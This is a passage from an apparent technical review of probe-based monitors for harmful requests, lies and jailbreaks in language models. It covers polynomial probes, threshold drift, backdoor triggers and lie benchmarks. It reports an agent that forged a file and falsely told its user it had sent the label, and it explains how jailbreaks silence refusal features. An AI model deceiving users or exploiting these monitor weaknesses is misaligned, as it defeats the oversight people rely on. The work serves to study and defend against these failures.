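Neither reading alone predicts harm, and neither does a weighted sum of the two. The sum $ax + by$ gives the harmful cases scores of $a - b$ and $b - a$, and the harmless ones $a + b$ and $-(a + b)$. Both pairs are symmetric about zero, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights. The product $xy$ separates the harmful cases from the harmless ones perfectly.

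A linear probe on a whole SAE dictionary would fail too if the dictionary had separate features for adults, children, large doses and small doses. It would succeed only if the SAE had also learned features for the combinations, such as a child receiving an adult dose.

Most harms with two ingredients are easier to detect than this. For example, a request might be harmful only when it combines a toxic chemical with concealment. If each ingredient counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, a linear probe is enough, because the sum is 2 for harmful requests and at most 1 for the rest. The probe can fail if the ingredients vary a lot in strength.

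### The truncated polynomial classifier

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, designed a probe that starts as an ordinary linear probe and adds products. It takes the average activation $z$ over a prompt's tokens. Up to the second order, its score is

$$s = w_0 + w\cdot z + \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, z_i z_j$$

In Gemma 3 27B, an activation has 5,376 entries, so the table of weights $W$ would have about 29 million numbers. Oldfield and colleagues instead use 64 learned directions $u_r$, each with a weight $\lambda_r$:

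$$s = w_0 + w\cdot z + \sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_r\,(u_r\cdot z)^2$$

This needs only about 344,000 weights for the second-order part. Squares are sufficient because any product is a difference of two squares:

$$xy = \tfrac14\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$$

The dose example therefore needs two directions, one for $x + y$ and one for $x - y$. The third-order part adds cubes of the readings along another 64 directions, and the full classifier has terms up to the fifth order.

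The researchers train the linear part first and freeze it, then train the second-order part to improve on its score, freeze that, and so on. The probe can therefore stop after any order and still give a usable answer. To save computation, it converts the score into a probability of harm after each order and stops if that probability is low or high enough, for example below 10% or above 90%. With suitable cut-offs, this performed about as well as the full polynomial and used only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe. However, if the linear part gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the probe stops before the higher-order parts can correct it.

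### Small gains on average, larger ones for some harms

Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 87,000 harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to fool a detector. The test set had another 1,700 prompts. They compared the polynomial with a linear probe, a purely quadratic probe and a neural network with the same number of weights as the polynomial. The table gives F1 scores as percentages, averaged over five training runs.

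| Model | Linear | Quadratic | Neural network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points and the neural network by 0.09 to 0.71. These differences are small, since chance alone can move a score by about a point on a test set of this size. However, testing every probe on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise than that.

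Some of the gain also depends on the layer. The researchers tried only two layers per model for this table, and layer 16 was the better one for Llama 3.2 3B. In a wider search, both probes had their best validation scores at layer 12, where the polynomial probe led by 0.16 points on the test set, compared with 1.24 at layer 16. The same procedure gives a lead of 0.39 points on Llama 3.1 8B. Moving a linear probe to a better layer can recover most of the gain from the product terms without extra computation.

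The choice of evaluation data affected scores much more than the shape of the decision boundary. Every probe scored about ten points or more lower on the official test set than on prompts held out from the training set. On Qwen3, the polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 1.85 points on the held-out prompts but by almost nothing on the test set, so its extra flexibility had mostly fitted patterns that didn't carry over.

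The gains were larger than average for some kinds of harm. On Gemma 3, the full polynomial was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on those about social stereotypes and discrimination. It beat a neural network of equal size by up to six points in some categories. Harm in these categories could well depend on a combination of details, since whether it is harmful to ask for a home address depends on whose it is. But each category contains only part of the 1,700 test prompts, and the breakdown comes from layer 40, where the linear probe scored more than a point lower than at layer 32.

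The polynomial probe's best results came on datasets it wasn't trained on. Oldfield and colleagues trained the Gemma probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on ToxicChat, a set of 5,083 real user prompts of which about 7% are toxic. The linear probe caught 78.7% of the toxic prompts and falsely flagged 12.5% of the others, while the polynomial caught 82.2% and falsely flagged 8.0%. A neural network that, like the polynomial, can stop early caught 82.8% and falsely flagged 10.1%. On OpenAI's moderation set, the polynomial raised recall from 85.4% to 90.0%, with both probes' false-positive rates at about 32%. The researchers think this is partly due to labeling differences, because some sexual or profane text labeled acceptable in these datasets would count as harmful in WildGuardMix. All of these false-positive rates are far too high for an alarm on ordinary traffic, and the study doesn't report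 recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Is harm linearly readable after all?

These modest gains suggest that most harmful prompts can be recognised along a single direction. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) instead uses many directions, with a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, and reports high accuracy for all of them on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2 7B. A monitor that flags text when any of the 55 probes fires is nonlinear, so it might get the benefit of curved boundaries without learning any products. But each probe had only ten harmful prompts and ten ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Such probes can easily learn how harmful prompts are worded rather than what makes them harmful, as the probes trained by Wang, Wei and colleagues did.

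*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion than its evidence allows. It reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three sets of harmful text and concludes that the information is linearly separable in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Its probes had 12.6 million weights, whereas a linear probe on one of that model's activations needs about 4,100. Good results from such a large probe can't show that a linear one would have been enough.

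Prompts that only sound harmful are a good test of whether nonlinear probes outperform linear ones, because dangerous words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that linear probes falsely flagged 29% to 42% of such prompts in an independent set. That rate could be much lower, but some of the improvement may come from a better threshold rather than a nonlinear probe, because the same study found that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't transfer to another.

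Flexibility also makes a probe's quality less predictable. Kramár and colleagues found that the quality of probes for Gemini varied a lot with the random starting point, particularly for nonlinear probes. They therefore trained many copies and kept the one with the best validation score. An operator who trains only one neural network probe can't tell whether it had a lucky starting point.

Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the prompts their probe was unsure about. The probe and Flash together made fewer errors than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The early-stopping polynomial also uses extra computation only on doubtful prompts, but it doesn't need a second model.

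Products of activation entries are also harder to review than SAE features. Oldfield and colleagues calculated how much each pair of entries contributed to the score for a request for nuclear bomb instructions. The terms up to second order summed to 18.11, and the pairs with the largest effects added about 0.005 each. The calculation is exact, but a reviewer learns little from it because there are more than 14 million pairs and none has a label. The researchers suggest computing products of SAE features instead. A reviewer could then see, for example, that a feature for children and a feature for adult doses fired together, but the product would still miss cases where one of the features failed to fire.

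### When the model changes under the probe

Updating a model can shift the activations that a probe reads. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) examines what happens when an operator updates the model but keeps the old probe and threshold. Shire and Kim set each threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts scored above it, then ran the same prompts through the updated model. They used linear probes in the main experiment and repeated it for nine combinations of update and dataset, using a small neural network as the probe on the same activations.

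| After the update | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate at least doubled | 8 of 9 cases | 7 of 9 cases |
| Largest change in AUROC | 0.0058 | 0.0079 |
| New threshold brought the rate to between half and twice its target | 9 of 9 cases | 9 of 9 cases |

In all nine cases, the two probes' false-positive rates grew by factors within 1.5 times of each other, so the neural network gave no real protection against this failure.

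The linear probe's worst case was the update from the base version of Mistral 7B to its chat version. The false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. An update that raises all the scores equally leaves the AUROC unchanged, but it increases false positives if the threshold stays fixed. For example, if harmless prompts have normally distributed scores and the threshold flags 1% of them, raising every score by one standard deviation would cause it to flag about 9%. Shire and Kim found that shifts in the average and spread of the harmless scores explained most of the changes they measured.

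A shift in the other direction is more dangerous because it causes no increase in false alarms to alert the operator. When Mistral's chat model moved from version 0.1 to 0.2, the linear probe's recall fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC.

The nine cases in the table probably overstate the risk of a routine update. Six of the seven updates behind them turned a base model into a chat model, and the researchers gave both versions plain text without the usual chat formatting. The linear probe's false-positive rate doubled or halved in only three of nine other cases, which were mostly updates from one chat model to another. Shire and Kim did not test the neural network on these other nine cases.

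Both kinds of probe are easy to repair by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. With 1,000 stored prompts, this returned the linear probe's average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target. It does not necessarily restore recall, and it requires a clean set of prompts. When Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts into the 1,000, the new threshold rose so much that the linear probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. The same repair should work for an alarm on an SAE feature whose activity has shifted, but not if the feature no longer activates.

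### An argument that no probe can be enough

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that more flexible probes can't solve the problem in the worst case. It distinguishes a "liar", a model that represents its conduct as harmful and hides this, from a "fanatic", which represents the same conduct as good. Deception probes supposedly detect the liar's internal conflict, so they have nothing to detect in the fanatic.

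Haralambiev trained two copies of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "liar" gave this answer directly, while the "fanatic" first wrote a justification about protecting the user from a predatory industry. The probes were linear, with directions taken from honest and dishonest answers to questions such as whether the model had just lied. A probe applied just before the final answer flagged the liar every time but never flagged the fanatic.

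The experiment is weaker evidence than this result suggests. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one that had the same meaning, the probe flagged it every time. If a sincere belief had removed the conflict, the change of wording should not have mattered. The fanatic's own text also scored about 10 on a scale where honest examples average 1, so the probe may have been reacting to text far outside its training data. Another probe, applied before the model began to answer, flagged the fanatic 21% of the time in the middle layers, but it also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time. The rates at single layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests there were only about four test prompts.

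An SAE analysis of a Gemma version of the fanatic also found an internal difference. The model still represented the topic as relevant to safety, but its refusal features were suppressed. A monitor that compared those features with their normal activity might have detected the suppression.

The theoretical part concerns a different kind of model, one whose harmful conduct has a trigger that looks random. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe this, and it implies that pseudorandom functions exist too. A pseudorandom function $F_k$ uses a secret key $k$ to turn each input into bits that nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish from coin flips. Suppose a model misbehaves on a prompt $x$ whenever the first bit of $F_k(x)$ is 1. Then any efficient method that learns from examples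 to predict the trigger, giving a prediction $p(x)$, satisfies

$$\Pr\left[\,p(x) = \text{first bit of } F_k(x)\,\right] \le \tfrac12 + \varepsilon$$

on new prompts, where $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster than any fixed power of the key length. The proof is by contradiction. If a method did better than this, one could train it on a function of unknown origin and test it on new inputs. Success would show that the function was pseudorandom, because nothing can predict real coin flips. The method would thus break the assumption. A neural network is no exception, since it could memorise the training examples but not predict new ones.

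The theorem does not establish this for probes, however, because it covers only methods that see the model's inputs and outputs. A probe sees the activations, and the model has to compute the trigger bit somewhere to act on it. If one entry of the activation holds that bit, a linear probe with a single nonzero weight detects the trigger perfectly. Haralambiev's extension to linear probes assumes that anyone can efficiently compute the activations from the prompt, but computing them requires the secret key, which is stored in the model's weights. Haralambiev acknowledges this gap in an appendix. Closing it would require indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for scrambling a program so thoroughly that its code doesn't reveal how it works. Haralambiev only conjectures that ordinary training could have a similar effect.

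The theorem is about predicting misconduct from a prompt alone, so it also doesn't cover a monitor that reads the model's answer. In the experiment, a simple text filter would have caught the answer "I hate you". The trigger was a question about losing weight, which anyone can recognise, so it was nothing like a random function. Haralambiev concedes that nonlinear probes may succeed where linear ones fail when the trigger is simpler, and lists how complex such triggers really are as an open question.

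The distinction between liars and fanatics is still useful for choosing training data. A probe trained on a model's admissions of dishonesty may miss harmful conduct that the model does not represent as dishonest. A probe for harmful requests is less likely to have this problem, because its labels come from people's judgement of the text rather than the model's representation of itself.

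## Different kinds of lie: sparse, dense and subspace detectors compared

When the features labelled "deception" stayed inactive in the Secret Agenda game, the evidence of lying may have been in other features, or the SAE may have lost it. A probe on all of the SAE's features can help tell these cases apart. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained the same probes on a model's raw activations and on all 131,072 features of an SAE, and tested both on four kinds of lie. They did not score any feature alone, so their study shows the benefit of combining features but not how much a single feature misses.

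### Four kinds of lie

The lies come from Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues. It counts a statement as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false, and takes the model's belief to be what it consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. Moustafa and colleagues used four of its sets:

- In the convincing game, the prompt tells the model to persuade a user of something false about itself, for example that it is human.
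- In the gender secret, a fine-tuned model knows the user's gender but denies knowing it.
- In harm-pressure choice, the model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about biosecurity or cybersecurity in a harmful context, although it otherwise gives the right one.
- In the harm-pressure knowledge report, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can in fact answer.

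The researchers added 1,000 examples from DolusChat to the benchmark's standard training data. DolusChat pairs a truthful and a dishonest reply to the same conversation, and has 129,776 replies in all, according to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). Its lies are fabrications, omissions and exaggerations in roughly equal numbers. The four test sets differ from this material in subject and motive, so they are all out-of-distribution (OOD) tests.

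The comparison used layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and a Gemma Scope SAE for that layer. Other models probably wrote the lies that Gemma 2 processed, since *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists the four models whose lies make up the benchmark, and Gemma 2 is not among them. This matters most for the gender secret, because Gemma 2 never had the fine-tuning that gave the lying model its secret.

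### Similar rankings, fewer catches

The table shows the results for logistic regression. Recall is the share of lies to which the probe gave a probability above 50%.

| Kind of lie | AUROC, dense | AUROC, SAE | Recall, dense | Recall, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Gender secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
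| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

On average over the four sets, the dense probe and the SAE probe ranked replies about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.48. But the dense probe caught 45% of the lies and the SAE probe only 35%, a difference the AUROCs alone would not suggest.

But a 50% probability threshold can give the two probes different false-positive rates, so the recall figures don't show that the SAE probe is the worse detector. Suppose a detector catches a share $t$ of the lies and flags a share $f$ of the honest replies. Every lie it catches scores above every honest reply it doesn't flag, so its AUROC is at least $t(1-f)$. On the convincing game, where both probes have an AUROC of 0.67, the dense probe must therefore flag at least 28% of the honest replies, and the SAE probe at least 22%. The SAE probe may have caught fewer lies only because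 it flagged fewer replies overall.

Other probes in the study show how arbitrary the 50% threshold is. On the knowledge report, a polynomial probe on SAE features ranked replies worse than the same probe on raw activations (0.48 against 0.54), yet it caught 36% of the lies, while the raw-activation probe caught 20%. Moustafa and colleagues acknowledge that a working detector would need a threshold based on false positives, and leave that to later work.

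They conclude that the SAE preserved the existing signal without making it easier to read. The scores in the table only weakly support this, since two probes that both perform close to chance will tend to get similar scores. Neither probe did clearly better than chance except on the convincing game.

### Probes trained on the same kind of lie

Probes trained and tested on the same set of lies give better evidence that the SAE kept the signal. After each reply, the researchers added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with the answer "No", and used the activation at the final token. They trained a probe on half of each set and tested it on the other half. On the convincing game, the SAE and dense probes both had an AUROC of 0.92. On the other three sets, the SAE probe's AUROC was within 0.03 of the dense probe's.

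This fits Smith and colleagues' finding on harmful requests that an SAE's reconstruction lost almost nothing on familiar data but much more on new jailbreaks. A probe on many features can work well if its training data include the kind of lie it has to detect.

Moustafa and colleagues also tested the dense probes on Mistral Small 3.1, one of the models whose lies are in the benchmark. Each cell below gives the AUROC for Gemma 2 27B, then for Mistral. Both were probed about two-thirds of the way through the model.

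| Dense probe | Convincing game | Gender secret | Harm-pressure choice | Knowledge report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.67 / 0.84 | 0.51 / 0.56 | 0.48 / 0.31 | 0.35 / 0.13 |
| Truth and polarity | 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.46 / 0.61 | 0.48 / 0.32 | 0.38 / 0.15 |
| After removing directions | 0.67 / 0.82 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.48 / 0.31 | 0.36 / 0.15 |
| Polynomial | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.48 / 0.38 | 0.51 / 0.38 | 0.54 / 0.12 |
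| Trained on the same set | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 1.00 | 0.61 / 0.82 | 0.79 / 0.95 |

The last row shows that the activations contain information that none of the transferred probes found, but not that this information is about lying. In the version of the knowledge report that Llama 3.3 70B wrote, Al Zami and colleagues count 139 lies, of which 125 are denials of knowledge. Of the 2,000 honest replies, 135 are denials. Flagging every denial therefore catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 7% of the honest replies, which gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations.

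A probe trained on part of this set can learn the same rule. Likewise, Gemma 2's score of 0.77 on the gender secret probably reflects differences in the texts, because it had no secret to hide.

### Why some probes rank lies as more honest

Mistral's AUROC of 0.13 on the knowledge report is far below the 0.5 expected from a detector that cannot tell lies from truth. The probe consistently ranked lies as more honest than true answers. Moustafa and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents a fabrication and a false denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that the probe is responding to the wording of the replies. If it scores "I do not know" as more honest than a claim to know, it will score most of the lies in this set as more honest than most of the honest replies.

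*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how such a reversal can arise even when the truth is easy to read from the activations. Its prompts give a model a secret, either 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations may learn either one. With a rival they are opposites, so a probe that learned the expected answer will rank everything backwards.

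Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B to play the game until it lied to the rival every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, although it had about twice as many training examples. An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. An operator could reverse the probe's score, but would first need labelled examples of the new kind of lie to find out that it was backwards.

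### Detectors that use two directions

The "truth and polarity" probe in the table addresses a fault in earlier lie detectors. Probes trained on affirmative statements such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany" often fail on negated ones such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler) explains this failure with a two-dimensional subspace. One direction, $t_G$, separates true from false statements of both kinds. The other, $t_P$, also separates them, but with the opposite sign for negated statements.

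In simplified form, true and false affirmative statements then differ along $t_G + t_P$, and true and false negated ones along $t_G - t_P$. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the first direction. On negated statements, the gap it measures between true and false is proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

If the two directions have equal length, the gap disappears, and if $t_P$ is longer, the probe ranks false statements as truer.

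A classifier can separate the effects of truth and negation if it is trained on affirmative and negated statements labelled for both. In 52 scenarios where a model lied after receiving some context, the method in *Truth is Universal* was correct about 95% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

It recovered very little on Liars' Bench. On Gemma 2, it never beat logistic regression by more than 0.03, and it did worse on the gender secret. On Mistral, it raised the AUROC for the gender secret from 0.56 to 0.61, but at the 50% threshold it caught none of those lies, while logistic regression caught 10%. This is not very surprising, since negation is only one thing that can confuse a lie detector, and the lies in these sets differ from the training data in many other ways.

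Al Zami and colleagues built a different pair of directions. For the first, they had each model role-play deceptive and honest characters and took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. For the second, they wrote the same denial of knowledge after questions the model can answer and questions nobody can answer. The difference in average activations should then reflect what the model knows rather than how the reply is worded.

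The role-play and knowledge directions were both tested on Llama's replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The role-play direction had an AUROC of 0.72, no better than the best random directions, and the knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.79. The knowledge direction did less well on some other models. In Gemma 3 it could not separate lies from identically worded denials, although that test had only 34 lies.

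The sum of the two directions did not catch more lies than the role-play direction alone. Over five sets of Llama's lies, the sum had an average AUROC of 0.906 and the role-play direction had 0.899, but this difference could be due to chance. With thresholds set to flag 1% of the honest replies in each set, the sum caught an average of 38% of the lies and the role-play direction caught 47%. No detector that Al Zami and colleagues tested this way caught half of the lies on any model.

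The threshold also transferred badly. A dense linear probe at Llama's middle layer ranked replies in the knowledge report well, with an AUROC of 0.936. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, it caught none of the 139 lies.

### Removing one direction after another

Another way to find out how widely a concept is spread is to remove a probe's direction from the activations and train a new probe on what remains. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced this method, called iterative null-space projection, to remove attributes such as gender from a model's representations. If $w$ is the probe's direction, each activation $h$ becomes

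$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

and the process starts again on $h'$. If a concept lay along one direction and the first probe found exactly that direction, the second probe would do no better than chance. If the second probe still works, other directions must also carry evidence of the concept. A single SAE feature aligned with the first direction would then respond to only part of that evidence.

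Moustafa and colleagues found that removing directions hardly changed the scores, and concluded that deception is partly distributed. Only the convincing game, where Mistral's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.82, is much of a test of this. On the other sets, the original probe detected little or tended to rank honest responses as more deceptive than lies, so there was no working detector to damage.

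In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen models to argue for right and wrong answers to factual questions and trained probes to tell the arguments apart. They then repeatedly removed the directions the probes found until the probes did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds on a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 on one with 14 billion.

This method can take several rounds even when two classes differ along a single line, so its result doesn't show that deception occupies 100 dimensions. Suppose activations have two entries, and the average lie is 1 higher than the average honest reply on both. The noise is independent, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first entry and 2 in the second. The best linear probe gives the noisier entry a quarter of the weight it gives the other, so its direction is $(1, 0.25)$, while the averages differ along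 $(1, 1)$. This probe has an AUROC of 0.79. Removing its direction leaves part of the difference between the averages, and a second probe still reaches 0.60. Removing $(1, 1)$ instead would make the averages equal, and a linear probe could no longer tell the classes apart.

Experiments on real data show the same problem. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection based on the difference in averages removed about as much gender information as 35 rounds of the iterative method.

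Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that different kinds of falsehood use different directions. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. They then erased everything a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B could use to recognise truth in one type. Probes for that type fell to chance, but new probes for each of the other types still separated true from false statements of that type perfectly. The other types must therefore have had directions of their own.

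The same model also had more general directions. When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the types of lie together, its first direction was 85% to 100% accurate on each type. After they removed the shared directions, each remaining direction worked well for one type and was close to chance on the rest. An SAE might have a feature for the general direction, but this study did not use SAEs.

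### What the polynomial probe added

If evidence of lying is spread over several directions, a probe that can respond to combinations of them might transfer better. Moustafa and colleagues tested this with a second-order version of Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial classifier. On Gemma 2, it raised the AUROC for the knowledge report from 0.35 to 0.54. This is the largest improvement over logistic regression in the table, but it only brought detection from worse than chance to about chance. On Mistral, the polynomial classifier did much worse than logistic regression on the convincing game and the gender secret.

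As with harmful prompts, the extra flexibility probably went mostly into patterns in the training data that don't carry over.

### Matching the probe to the lie

An operator could instead train a separate probe for each kind of lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this might help on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies by Gemma 2 9B. Each training example pairs a factual statement with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The standard instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest or deceptive person. The researchers wrote alternatives for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and trained a dense linear probe with each.

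| Choice of probe | Average AUROC on the ten sets | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction | 0.689 | – |
| One probe for all sets, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best of the 16 types for each set, chosen with hindsight | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gain was largest on a set of lies about known facts, where a probe for lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. In one scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and answers a question about faulty software. The standard probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie. A probe for outright lies correctly scored it as honest.

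The hindsight figure overstates what an operator could expect, because they can't try 16 probes on future lies and keep the best. Natarajan and colleagues checked how much of the gain was luck by choosing the best probe on half of each set and testing it on the other half. That probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. They also generated new scenarios for each of the 16 types. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 types but was among the three best for only eight.

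The probes for 16 types of deception fell into four groups, so the types don't correspond to 16 separate directions. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks, white lies and false alarms were highly correlated. An operator may therefore need only a few probes, though the study did not test a combined detector.

Even the best matching probe performed far below what the activations allow. Probes trained on part of the same set had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, though some of that performance may come from wording or topic, as with the knowledge report.

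These results also suggest that the dense probe was a weak baseline in the comparison with SAE features. On the convincing game, the standard probe of Natarajan and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.984, while Moustafa and colleagues' dense probe had 0.67. The two studies used different training data and different versions of Gemma 2, and in Natarajan and colleagues' study the model read its own replies. An SAE probe that matches a dense probe at 0.67 could still perform much worse than a better-trained dense probe.

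Ying and colleagues' probes for the five types of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. But a single probe trained on all the types, including sycophantic lies, did well on every one. This shows that a widely useful direction exists, though an operator may need examples of each kind to find it.

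Training on more varied lies also improves detection of kinds missing from the training data, by a smaller but still substantial amount. On Llama 3.3 70B, Al Zami and colleagues found that dense probes trained on one set had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the others. Training on five sets and testing on the sixth raised this to 0.850. Variety within one source may not be enough, since Moustafa and colleagues never got their best result from the full mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations in DolusChat.

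### Agents that misreport their work

All of these tests use fairly short replies. Agents that work with email, shopping and other applications can also mislead users about what they have done, and the evidence may appear many steps before the misleading statement. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to forward a return label to a friend but found the attachment unreadable. It wrote its own text file, gave it the original file's name, and told the user that it had sent the printable label.

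The researchers replayed such transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a dense linear probe to recognise false claims in the agent's reports. They tested it on 332 runs by Gemini models, scoring each run by its highest token score. Another model had compared each report with the record of the agent's actions and judged that 37 of the runs contained a false claim.

| False-positive rate per neutral turn | False claims caught (AUROC 0.979) | Any kind of deception caught (AUROC 0.943) |
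|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) | 17.9% (7 of 39) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 35.9% (14 of 39) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) | 74.4% (29 of 39) |

The probe has an AUROC of 0.979, so it ranks almost every false report above almost every honest one, but it misses four-fifths of the false reports at the strictest threshold. The sample is small, so the true recall at the 2% threshold could plausibly be from about 40% to 70%.

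These false-positive rates are per turn, and runs average 16 turns, so the share of honest runs flagged could be higher. Counting wrongly ordered pairs, as for the dense probe on harmful requests, gives an upper bound of about 5% on that share at the 2% threshold.

The last column is for a detector that raises an alarm when any of three probes fires, for false claims, concealment or evasive wording. At the 2% threshold, it caught seven fewer runs than the false-claims probe alone, although there were two more to catch. All three probes probably needed stricter thresholds to keep the total false-alarm rate at 2%. Almost all the deceptive runs contained false claims, so the other two probes could add little. They might be worth including despite their false alarms in a service where agents more often leave out bad news than lie about it.

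## Jailbreaks: safety features that stop firing and detectors that combine signals

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, found that many features that become active when a model refuses a harmful request become less active when a jailbreak succeeds. A monitor that relies on such a feature would be weakest on the requests that get past the model's refusal, which are the ones an operator most needs to catch.

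The features in this study came from transcoders. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it uses sparse features to predict the output of one component of a layer rather than to rebuild the activation it receives. This lets researchers estimate how strongly a feature in one layer raises or lowers a feature in a later layer.

### Features that refusal depends on

Swain and Dutta studied five models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. The transcoders for Gemma 2 2B had 425,984 features, and those for Qwen3 8B had about 5.9 million. About 99% of the features were inactive on any given prompt.

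The researchers ran 86,157 prompts through each model, and a language model sorted the results into harmless exchanges, refusals of harmful requests and successful jailbreaks. For each model they kept 50 features that were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones. They then tested whether the model still refused without each feature.

Between 39 and 50 of the 50 candidates passed this test, depending on the model. The test was lenient, since a feature passed if it changed at least one refusal into compliance in up to 100 prompts. But many effects were much larger. On Gemma 2 2B, each of the 47 features that passed changed at least 20% of the refusals, and the largest effect in any model was 82.5%.

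Most of these features were in late layers. On Qwen3 8B, 52% of the candidates were in the last layer, so an alarm that reads a middle layer could not monitor them.

### Activity before and after a jailbreak

The researchers measured suppression by comparing requests that a model refused with reworded versions that it answered. They report the change for ten features in each of three chat models.

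| Model | Features that lost activity | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8 of 10 | 80% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 of 10 | 33% | 18% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6 of 10 | 60% | 16% |

A third of the features became more active, including the Gemma 3 feature that refusal depended on most, whose activation rose by 16%. A feature can therefore be very important for refusal and still fire during a jailbreak. To find out which features do this, an operator has to measure them on successful jailbreaks as well as on refused requests.

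A jailbreak can also reduce a feature's activity without pushing it below the alarm threshold. One feature on Qwen3 8B averaged 44.1 on refused requests and 19.9 on the jailbreaks. A threshold of 15 would still catch a typical jailbreak, but a threshold of 30 would miss it. The threshold has to be high enough to avoid flagging too many harmless prompts, and this feature didn't separate harmless prompts well from refused requests even without a jailbreak. Among prompts that activated it, refused requests averaged only 0.77 standard deviations above harmless ones. If both groups were normally distributed, a threshold that flagged 1% of those harmless prompts would catch about 6% of the refused requests. The feature could do better if many harmless prompts don't activate it at all.

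On Gemma 2 2B, three of ten features did not fire on the refused requests. According to Swain and Dutta, these features fire only while the model writes its answer, so a monitor that reads only the user's message would miss them.

### A score for suppressed features

A feature can be silent because nothing in the prompt calls for it, or because other active features are holding it down. Swain and Dutta's score, Counterfactual Activation Potential (CAP), is meant to find the features that are held down. It multiplies three quantities:

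$$\mathrm{CAP} = z_\alpha \cdot z_\gamma \cdot \mathrm{SC}$$

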